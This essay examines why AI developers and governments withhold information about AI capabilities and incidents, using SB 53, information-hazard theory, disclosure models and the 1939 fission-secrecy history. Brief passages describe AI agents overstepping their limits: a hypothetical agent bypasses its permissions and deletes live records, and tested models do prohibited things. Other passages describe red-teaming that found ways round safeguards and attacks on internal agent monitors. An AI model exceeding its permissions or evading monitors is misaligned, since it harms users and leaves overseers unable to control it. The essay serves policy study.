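# Voluntary and legally required secrecy about AI capabilities and incidents

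## What developers withhold, and who decides

Companies and governments withhold part of what they know about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, how developers produced those capabilities, and what has gone wrong with the systems. Most of this knowledge starts out inside a small number of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their staff run the tests and see the failures first. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an information asymmetry in which a developer knows what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but much of this never reaches anyone outside.

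Developers have mostly decided for themselves what to withhold, either by choice or under an informal promise. This is voluntary restraint, meaning they would face no legal penalty for publishing. Since 2024, laws in the European Union, California and elsewhere have begun to limit that discretion by defining what a company may withhold and sometimes letting an official check. The two approaches overlap more than their names suggest.

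### Capability information and incident information

Capability information covers what an AI system can do, how its developer built it to do so, and any dangerous results it has produced. If testers at a company find that an unreleased model can write working attack code for a flaw in a popular home router, both the finding and the code are capability information. Much capability information is more routine. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) look at models that companies use in-house for sensitive work such as AI research. They want to know whether such a model is a variant of one already on sale, how it scores on tests relevant to automating AI research, what share of the company's internal computing it uses, and whether it is a large advance on the public models in a field like offensive hacking.

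Incident information describes events in which an AI system did, or nearly did, something harmful, unauthorised or unintended. Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) is told to clear out a test server but deletes a customer's live records instead. That is an incident, and it would still be one if an engineer had stopped the agent just before the deletion. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported since July 2026 that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had prohibited, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*.

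One event can yield both kinds of information. The deletion is an incident, and the method the agent used to get past its permissions is a capability. The distinction is still useful because publishing them does different damage. People could learn to do harm from a description of a capability, whereas a description of an incident mostly hurts the company's reputation or its position in court, unless it is detailed enough to work as instructions.

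### Three audiences

A developer can disclose a finding to the public, disclose it to a restricted audience, or keep it inside the organisation. Restricted disclosure means telling a regulator, an outside reviewer or the party at risk, but not the public. People use "secret" for both restricted disclosure and complete withholding, so they misunderstand each other when they argue about it. In November 2026, outside cryptographers and the US government had drafts of Anthropic's papers on attacking encryption while everyone else spent days speculating, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). A critic can fairly call that secrecy, and the company can fairly reply that it told people who could judge the work.

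In practice, when a developer withholds a finding, nobody else can act on it. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the AI evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Nobody outside the company could have done this if Anthropic had kept the systems' workings entirely to itself.

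Restricted disclosure is also the popular compromise. Charnock and colleagues would give the public high-level summaries and keep the details for regulators, or for third parties under non-disclosure agreements. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that sensitive commercial information can go to government at little risk if the government can assure good information security. That condition is very important because the information can leak from each new recipient.

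Outsiders learn of a withheld finding only when someone leaks it, reports it to the authorities or admits it later, so any tally of what companies withhold will miss some findings.

### Law can forbid publication, or demand it

Developers can withhold information voluntarily, or a law or order can forbid them to publish it. The familiar example of such mandated secrecy is classification, the formal government marking that limits who may see a document. Most AI law falls outside both categories. A law can also require disclosure but let companies leave out listed kinds of information, which is mandated disclosure with exceptions. Bengio and colleagues group the EU's AI Act, South Korea's framework act and California's SB 53 together because all three impose transparency requirements.

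California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish certain safety documents. They may redact passages where necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The clause permits redaction but doesn't require it, so withholding is still voluntary within the limits set by the legislature.

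The same act does impose a small secrecy requirement on the state. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services, which collects reports of serious incidents, must produce an anonymised yearly summary that leaves out anything that would compromise those same interests. The secrecy under even a single statute therefore cannot be neatly classified as voluntary or mandated.

### Six questions to ask of any arrangement

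A more useful approach is to take an arrangement apart:

1. What does it cover?
2. Who decides what to withhold, and by what criterion?
3. Who still gets to know?
4. Who checks?
5. When does the withholding end?
6. What happens to a violator?

In March, testers at Larch, an invented company, find that an unreleased model can, without human guidance, break into control software used by many water-treatment plants. Larch's engineers already use this model every day. The testers write a forty-page report that describes the attack step by step.

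If Larch has signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, it has promised to be transparent with the public about how it assesses and manages risk. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, quotes the exception, which applies where transparency would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The promise covers Larch's finding, but Larch itself weighs its commercial losses against the benefit to society. It should still share the details with "trusted actors" such as its home government, "as appropriate", and Larch also judges what is appropriate. It would probably call the maker of the control software. Nobody outside Larch is responsible for checking whether the right people were told or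 whether the commercial concern was real. There is no deadline for disclosure, so Larch might publish when the software maker ships a fix, when a rival announces the same result, or never. The commitments carry no legal penalty if Larch buries the report.

Larch's testers made the discovery, but their contracts very likely forbid them to talk about it, whereas the company is withholding it by choice.

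In AGORA's text of SB 53, the fullest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Larch meets both conditions. The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed type. The listed types include cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. Tampering with a city's water could plausibly do harm on that scale, so the finding is probably covered.

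Larch still writes the documents and chooses what to cut, but it now needs a reason that the statute allows. It could cite public safety to withhold the attack steps. Larch has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys the model, which under the act means making it available to third parties for use. Until then, the only scheduled disclosure of the risk is a confidential summary of Larch's assessment of the risks from internal use, which it sends to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summary is exempt from the state's public records law.

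Checking is the weakest part of the act's rules on redaction. When Larch redacts a published document, it must describe and justify the cut, as far as the underlying concern allows, and keep the full text for five years. The act names no official who routinely reads the full text. The person most likely to catch an improper redaction is one of Larch's own testers. The act forbids Larch to silence or punish employees responsible for assessing catastrophic risks if they have reasonable cause to report a violation, or a substantial danger to the public from such a risk, to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. The act sets no end date for redactions and never requires Larch to publish what it cut. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2 per cent of the year's revenue.

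In the weeks after the discovery, then, the public may know nothing about Larch's model under SB 53, just as under the voluntary promise. Under the law, however, a state office will have a summary, and Larch can be taken to court for a materially misleading statement about the risk unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. If the model had escaped Larch's control, attacked a real plant and made people ill, Larch would have had to report the incident to the same office within 15 days.

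### Why organisations withhold

The respectable reason for Larch's silence is that the report is an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines the term as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper distinguishes several ways such information can spread. The forty pages of attack steps are a data hazard. The news that an AI model can do this at all is an idea hazard, because it may be all a capable attacker needs to start work. A press release about the vulnerability of water plants is an attention hazard, even if experts already knew of the weakness, because it shows attackers where to look. Redacting the attack steps removes the data hazard but leaves the idea and attention hazards in place.

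Bostrom's definition of an information hazard doesn't specify who suffers the harm. He points out that a criminal's hiding place is an information hazard from the criminal's point of view when the police learn of it. His catalogue includes dangers from enemies, but also losses to competitors and embarrassment. Calling something an information hazard therefore doesn't justify withholding it.

AI developers have roughly five motives for secrecy. One is to prevent misuse, as with Larch's attack. A related motive is to protect the developer's own security. Charnock and colleagues note that details of safeguards could help adversaries, or a misaligned model, evade them. Developers most commonly cite commercial advantage, often reasonably, because a shift of computing power towards internal use can reveal a company's research strategy to its rivals. A company may also want to avoid embarrassment,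 for instance when it lets its models work with little human oversight and expects regulators or the public to object. The last motive is to limit legal exposure.

Outsiders often cannot tell which of these motives is behind a company's secrecy. Training data is the clearest example. Companies say their datasets are commercially sensitive, and a dataset that rivals don't have is a real advantage. Belfield reports the allegation that companies withhold this information because it would reveal scraped copyrighted material and supply evidence for lawsuits. Bengio and colleagues accept intellectual property, competition and model security as legitimate grounds for saying little about data, but add that the same silence can conceal problematic practices. A company may well have all these motives at once. Its spokesperson can mention only the most presentable one without lying, and the evidence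 of how much the others mattered is usually inside the company.

Governments also withhold information about AI. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems under a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and found 139 new ways round the safeguards. NIST never published the report. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, several people told the magazine WIRED that officials held it back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected hostility to diversity topics in particular. Another theory was that the government's interest had moved to AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. The whole account relies on unnamed sources, and NIST declined to comment.

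Comparing companies provides weak evidence about whether a developer needs to keep something secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. IBM scored 95 and disclosed six items that no other company did, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. If one firm can publish an item and stay in business, a rival's claim that it must keep the same item secret seems less convincing. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may reward openness more than consumers do, and its models may involve fewer secrets that competitors want.

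Avoiding embarrassment can also be a defensible reason for secrecy. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found that members voiced less dissent after the Fed began publishing detailed transcripts, and that the quality of debate seemed to fall. Engineers may similarly stop writing down their doubts if they expect them to become public.

### What silence costs

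The water plant operators need Larch's finding most, because they can't prepare for an attack they haven't heard of. Restricted disclosure can reach all of them only if Larch or the software maker knows who they are, which is unlikely for widely used software. The NIST exercise had the same problem. Company representatives attended, but developers who weren't there got no report on the 139 methods.

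When developers withhold information about their models, researchers lose the ability to check their work. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so independent scientists cannot simply repeat the work to see what a company left out. They also describe research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. An auditor who cannot find out what data a company used will struggle to judge whether it took that precaution.

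Voters and legislators lose out less directly. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made early, on thin evidence, may be useless or harmful, while waiting for good evidence leaves society exposed. When developers withhold information, there is even less evidence to go on. Belfield argues that governments that first hear of a powerful model from a company's blog post are liable to scramble and overreact, whereas early notice would give cybersecurity agencies, schools and job centres time to prepare.

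Developers may be publishing less of this information. The average score in the index by Wan and colleagues fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall could be due to changes in the index, since they rewrote many of the indicators and added companies. But most of the developers they scored in both years also fell, Meta by 29 points and Mistral by 37.

Although Bostrom catalogues many hazards, he thinks the best response is often to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because ignorance is often the greater danger. A developer may well fail to reach that conclusion when it should. Larch may face the lawsuit or lose its lead over rivals if it publishes, whereas most of the harm from its silence falls on plant operators and their customers, who have no part in the decision.

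## Why restraint by one group often fails

Suppose Larch has good reasons to keep its attack on the water-plant software secret. Its silence protects the plants only while everyone else who knows of the attack, or could work it out, also stays quiet. Fairly simple formulas show how much one company's restraint helps and what would have to change for it to help more.

### One optimist is enough

Assume that five companies have found the attack, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that every company sincerely wants what is best for the public. Each still has to judge the danger for itself, and each has some probability p of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. If n companies judge independently, the chance that none of them makes this mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

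1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each holder of a piece of information independently has a 10 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent with five holders and 88 per cent with twenty. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It has the same structure as an auction in which the winner overpays because the highest of many estimates of the item's value is usually too high.

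In their model, p depends on how harmful publication would be. Each holder perceives the true value of publishing plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single holder publishes by mistake about 16 per cent of the time, and with four holders the chance that at least one publishes is about 50 per cent. At three standard deviations below zero, even twenty holders produce a mistaken publication less than 3 per cent of the time. The curse is therefore mostly a problem for findings whose danger is debatable, since nearly everyone would recognise a catastrophic one.

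The formula also assumes that the holders' errors are independent, which is doubtful for AI developers because they hire from the same places, run similar tests and read each other's papers. If all twenty always reached the same verdict, the chance of a mistaken publication would stay at 10 per cent. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged separately the other half, the chance would be 49 per cent. Thinking alike makes the twenty companies less likely to publish something by mistake, but more likely to all withhold something the public needs.

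A careful holder can correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision makes a difference only if it is the most optimistic holder, so it should ask what the finding is probably worth if that is the case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the caution required when true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. A lone holder should publish whenever its estimate is above zero, but one of two holders should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and one of four for an estimate above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects on similar grounds to the common view that the curse is an inherent flaw of collective action. In practice, Larch would struggle to make this correction because it needs to know roughly how many others have the attack, and they are keeping it secret too. If the holders compare notes or vote, they may have to disclose the attack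 itself.

Some people think the unilateralist's curse often does good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues use this example themselves and concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, a concession that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises. But they add that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the harmful ones, and that past societies may have had too much deference for other reasons.

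Both sides can accept that one willing holder is enough to make a finding public. If publication is beneficial, this is an advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that if one state works out how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend and shares the solution, others will probably adopt it. The unilateralist's curse is a reason to worry about many holders only when there is already reason to think publication would do more harm than good.

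### How long silence lasts

Even if no current holder publishes, someone else may rediscover the attack. Suppose each of n rivals finds it at a constant rate of r times a year, independently of the others. The rates add up, so the first rediscovery comes on average after

1/(nr) years

For four rivals, each at a rate of 0.5 a year, the average wait until the first gets there is six months, although any one of them alone would take two years on average. The wait varies widely, with a 15 per cent chance that a rival gets there in the first month and a 14 per cent chance that none has after a year.

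Six months is valuable if someone uses it to fix the software. If any rival who finds the attack publishes it, and the software maker and the plants complete a fix at a rate of m a year, they finish before the first rival finds the attack with probability m/(m + nr). That probability is 67 per cent if a fix takes three months on average, and 20 per cent if it takes two years because small utilities rarely update their control systems. If Larch tells nobody, no one works on a fix, and its silence only postpones the attacks. That could still be worthwhile if the plants are about to replace the software anyway.

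This simplifies a result in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which also allows for a planned publication date. In one of the paper's examples, defenders take two years on average to deploy a fix, and attackers take three months to obtain an equivalent tool. A one-year head start then protects the defenders only 11 per cent of the time, and an unlimited one would do hardly any better.

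Nobody knows r for most findings, but there is some evidence on how long leading models stay ahead. Commey reports a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. On cyber tasks, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months in the institute's tests from January to September 2025. This suggests that withholding a leading model now delays access to similar capabilities by about half a year, though Commey rightly warns that the gap between release dates doesn't measure how long an attacker needs to obtain a model and use it.

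The rate of rediscovery is probably rising for software flaws. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that AI agents let many parties find the same flaw cheaply and independently, which removes the head start that secrecy used to give defenders. Rediscovery also happened with the circuits for attacking encryption that Google had held back. The timing of rivals' discoveries is also unlikely to be independent, because rivals tend to get better tools at around the same time. Larch might have a quiet year and then see three rediscoveries in a month.

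### The race for credit and sales

So far every holder has been public-spirited. Now suppose Larch wants the credit. It publishes immediately when

G > qL

where G is what it expects to lose by waiting, L is the penalty for publishing and q is the chance that whoever imposes the penalty detects the breach. Most of G is the risk that a rival publishes first.

Suppose that being first is worth $20 million to Larch in sales and recruitment, being second is worth nothing, and publishing early would cost it $5 million in lost goodwill. A responsible delay would last six months. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of its four rivals would beat it in that time, so waiting would cost Larch an expected $12.6 million. The table shows how different arrangements change its decision.

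| Arrangement | Expected loss from waiting (G) | Expected penalty (qL) | Larch's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval only | $12.6 million | $5 million | Publish |
| Disapproval, and a scooped holder keeps 80% of the credit | $2.5 million | $5 million | Wait |
| Disapproval and a $10 million fine, certain detection | $12.6 million | $15 million | Wait |
| The same, with a 50% chance of detection | $12.6 million | $7.5 million | Publish |
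| Every rival also has to wait, and does | $0 | $5 million | Wait |

Reputation affects L, but it can also raise G if the field admires whoever publishes first. Delayed credit lowers G. For example, Larch could deposit a sealed, dated description of the attack, and colleagues could agree to honour the date. A law adds a fine to L and can raise q through inspectors or protected whistleblowers. If the law binds every rival, it also removes most of G, since nobody can overtake Larch while Larch waits. A voluntary agreement could do the same, but each member would have to trust the others to keep to it with $20 million at stake.

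A company that breaks a rule against publishing is easy to catch, because it has to put its name on the work to get credit, but one that illegally stays silent is much harder to catch. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, so if California discovered one hidden incident in ten, the expected fine for hiding one would be at most $100,000. A company could lose far more than that if disclosing the incident drove away a large customer.

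*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a related race, in which companies choose how fast to develop AI. In the model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. These figures are illustrative. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and sets the strength of competition in the model to match.

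In this model, if every lab published its capability findings at once, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Withholding findings lets a lab win the race, which gives it a reason to compete. This result runs against the usual case for secrecy. Gan notes that real publication falls well short of this ideal: releases come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals read the papers too.

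Companies can also profit from withholding their models. Commey points out that a developer which keeps a model on its own servers protects its subscription revenue and its hold over customers, whether or not this makes anyone safer. Such a company may withhold more than is good for society. Another may publish too much because a free model undercuts a competitor, while the harm from misuse falls on other people.

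### What outsiders infer from silence

A company that says nothing still gives outsiders some evidence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981) argued that under the right conditions a company cannot hide anything by staying silent. If every developer has had a safety audit graded from A to E, and buyers know this, the developers with an A will publish it. Buyers then assume that a silent developer has at best a B, so those with a B publish too, to avoid being taken for something worse. The same reasoning applies to C and then D, until only the developers with an E are silent and buyers can infer their grade. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI incidents, there would be little need for a law requiring disclosure.

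It depends on several conditions, however. Disclosures have to be truthful, which requires strong laws against fraud, as *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out. Disclosing also has to have no downside for the developer. If publishing a grade has a downside, developers below some threshold will keep quiet, and buyers can't tell a C from an E. The downside is considerable for capability findings, because a description that impresses customers may also help competitors and attackers.

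The most important condition for incidents is that outsiders know there is something to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tried to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises his answer that when investors are unsure whether a manager knows anything, they can't tell whether a silent manager is withholding information or has none. Similarly, a developer with no incidents has no simple way to prove that nothing happened. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds the same obstacle in several later models.

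Bayes' rule shows how much cover this gives. Let i be the probability that a company had a serious incident this year, and d the share of incidents that companies disclose. The probability that a silent company had one is

i(1 − d)/(1 − id)

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a company has had an incident. If companies disclose 60 per cent of incidents, a company that reports nothing has about a 15 per cent chance of having had one. If they disclose 95 per cent, the chance is about 2 per cent. Silence is therefore reassuring only where disclosure is the norm. A company that hides an incident in such an industry benefits from the honesty of the others, because outsiders will almost certainly believe that nothing happened.

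Real audiences seem to be more trusting than the formula assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The public rarely gets such feedback about AI companies, since it may never learn of incidents they withheld. But this was a laboratory game, and a regulator or an insurer would presumably be harder to fool.

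Silence about capabilities can be revealing, because outsiders often know who was working on what. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov guessed that there was a secret American bomb project when papers on fission stopped appearing. If several AI companies suddenly stopped publishing on one topic, rivals could similarly guess that they were working on it in secret.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

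None of these calculations shows that publication would be harmful. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives questions for judging this. The questions about attackers are whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. The questions about defenders are whether they already knew, whether a fix exists, and how hard the fix is to spread.

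How much publication helps defenders varies greatly between fields. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix out automatically, and attackers may well find the flaw on their own, so publishing after a short delay tends to help defenders. By contrast, when a researcher published a method in 2003 for deriving a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

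Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which cannot be patched like software. For example, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the habit of trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe consider only security, so the other benefits of open science could still outweigh the harm.

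That argument dates from the debate over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019. AI systems have since become good at hacking. A finding like Larch's partly concerns a software flaw, which someone can fix. But it also shows what the model can do to other software, and patching one control system doesn't remove that ability.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. They would have researchers ask instead which decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise every group could point to the others and all would publish. They do, however, take into account that attackers might make the same discovery independently. Their advice is sensible for setting a norm, but rivals may still publish, and Larch would be unwise to plan its defences as if they had agreed not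 to.

Commey uses some of these considerations to model how withholding affects welfare when a developer already has a dangerous but useful AI model. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare chooses among four policies: keep the AI model under the developer's control, give it to selected defenders first and publish it later, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. If the developer keeps control, skilled attackers and ordinary defenders each obtain a substitute after a random time, by developing, stealing or buying one. Commey also includes opportunists, who mostly cause harm once an AI model is easy to get.

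Withholding a model gives skilled attackers an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In the baseline case, attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43. After a year of withholding, 61 per cent of skilled attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50 per cent of defenders. Immediate release would give access to the remaining 39 per cent of attackers and 50 per cent of defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release helps defenders more. This comparison doesn't settle whether to release the model, because opportunists would also gain access and nobody can recall the weights.

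Under the baseline assumptions, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3 per cent, control in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted release in 6.8 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, and the share for control rose to 32.3 per cent when he widened the input ranges and fell to 7.7 per cent when he narrowed them.

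The model makes the strong assumptions that the developer keeps to its announced policy, that a substitute is either adequate or useless, and that attackers and defenders acquire substitutes independently at constant rates. Its values are illustrative, because nobody has measured how quickly attackers find substitutes or how many people would misuse an open model. The model does show that a claim like "withholding buys time" is incomplete unless it specifies who gains the time.

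Landolt and colleagues reach a compatible result by modelling a game between a lab, an attacker and a defender. Public release gives both sides the new model and a complete embargo gives it to neither, so defenders gain an advantage only if they get early access. Mozilla used early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. A panel of language models estimated what each side in the game can do, so the game's numbers are less reliable than its logic.

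### The errors a legal rule adds

A law can bind holders who would never have joined a voluntary agreement, but only within its territory. If it silenced two of Larch's four rivals but the other two were abroad, the expected delay would rise from six months to a year. Bostrom and colleagues note that where people defer to national laws, the curse reappears between nations, because the country that most favours an action is the most likely to allow it.

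A law may also cover too much, because dangerous findings are rare and legislators have to describe them in general terms. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 findings are dangerous, and a rule covers 45 of those along with a fifth of the harmless ones. It then suppresses 235 findings, 190 of them harmless. A threshold based on capability alone is particularly crude because, as Commey observes, two equally capable models may call for different treatment if attackers can easily find a substitute for one of them.

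The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. When any one party can block an action, adding reviewers can make a mistaken block more likely. If five agencies must each approve a harmless paper, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, they will block it 41 per cent of the time.

Officials may also act too late. There is a 78 per cent chance that one of Larch's four rivals will have found the attack by the end of a nine-month review. An order to keep it secret would then restrain Larch, and perhaps the people trying to fix the software, while the attack circulated elsewhere. Rules that set a fixed technical threshold also become outdated, though more slowly, unless somebody has the authority to revise them.

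Finally, officials usually know less about the model than its developer does, and much of what they know comes from the developer. They can hire their own testers, but the testers need access and time, which lengthens the review. However, the developer has this advantage only with its own systems. Although Larch knows exactly how its attack works, a government's intelligence services are more likely to know whether a hostile state already has it.

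## How physicists withheld fission research, 1939 to 1946

In 1939 a few physicists faced the same problem as Larch, except that the danger was a possible atomic bomb rather than an attack on water plants. They had dangerous results, they knew that rivals were close behind, and they had no legal rules to follow. They first tried to agree to withhold publication, but the effort collapsed within weeks. A year later many of the same people tried again, and that agreement held until the end of the war.

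The argument was about neutrons, the particles that split uranium nuclei. If each split releases enough new neutrons to cause more than one further split on average, the reaction multiplies and could drive a power station or a bomb. Some neutrons always escape or are absorbed by other material, so physicists could tell from the number released per split whether such a chain reaction was possible.

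### The agreement that failed

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, was worrying about chain reactions before anyone had discovered fission. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), the leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the version he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted money from the patent, and they disliked secrecy on principle.

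News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they had both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down an unlikely danger and to Szilard meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that he might send a cable in some weeks asking for secrecy, but that nobody had decided anything yet. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. When no cable came, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

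The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publishing them.

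When Fermi learned of the Paris paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also expected Joliot to stop publishing if the Americans kept withholding their papers, because they would be able to read his results without sharing their own.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full proposal to Halban. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing until it was certain that no harm would follow. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime.

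The plan quickly won support. Two prominent British physicists backed it and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr agreed, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that physicists could hide important results from military experts. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, was especially useful because nearly all important American physics papers passed through his office.

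The Paris group refused, cabling around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported neutron work by Richard Roberts at Carnegie. Szilard answered that Roberts had seen only neutrons that emerge some seconds after fission, which he considered harmless. Joliot replied that he favoured publishing at once.

Accounts of Joliot's reasons for refusing differ. Weart, relying partly on what the team remembered later, lists a belief in open science, a fear that others would publish first, and a need for priority to raise money for nuclear power. The French also doubted that private manuscripts would stay out of German and Soviet hands. Joliot gave a narrower explanation in a letter to Szilard on 19 April, writing that his only reason was that journals and newspapers were already explaining the energy that fission could release. He accepted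 the principle of an agreement, but thought it had to cover every laboratory likely to work on the question. The letter is better evidence than memories from decades later, though Joliot may have been reluctant to mention money and priority to Szilard, whom he had just turned down.

The 1939 scheme would have protected credit by recording when each paper was received. This did not satisfy the French, because a date in an editor's files would not help them raise money if a competitor announced the result first. They also had little reason to believe that everyone else would wait. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

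George Pegram, the senior physicist deciding for Columbia, concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the group released its papers. On 22 April *Nature* published the Paris team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart holds that the French paper set off official research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. So many laboratories were interested in fission by then that withholding the paper might only have delayed those letters by some months.

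### What was different in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Almost a hundred articles on the subject had appeared worldwide by early October, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*.

Szilard could at least hold back his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper concluding that a reactor made of uranium and carbon would probably work, and he asked for a delay. His correspondence with Tate and Madeline Mitchell, the publications manager, shows that the delay took little formal procedure. Mitchell kept the manuscript in her office and didn't send it to the printer. Szilard was also using the paper to put pressure on the government, since Albert Einstein told officials that it would be published in due course if the government had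 no interest in the work.

The government was interested, but it would not take charge of secrecy. In April an admiral at a meeting of its uranium committee suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary. Szilard had pointed out to the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, that secrecy most harms physicists who have not yet made a name for themselves, and had proposed extra pay as compensation. The committee remained almost inactive.

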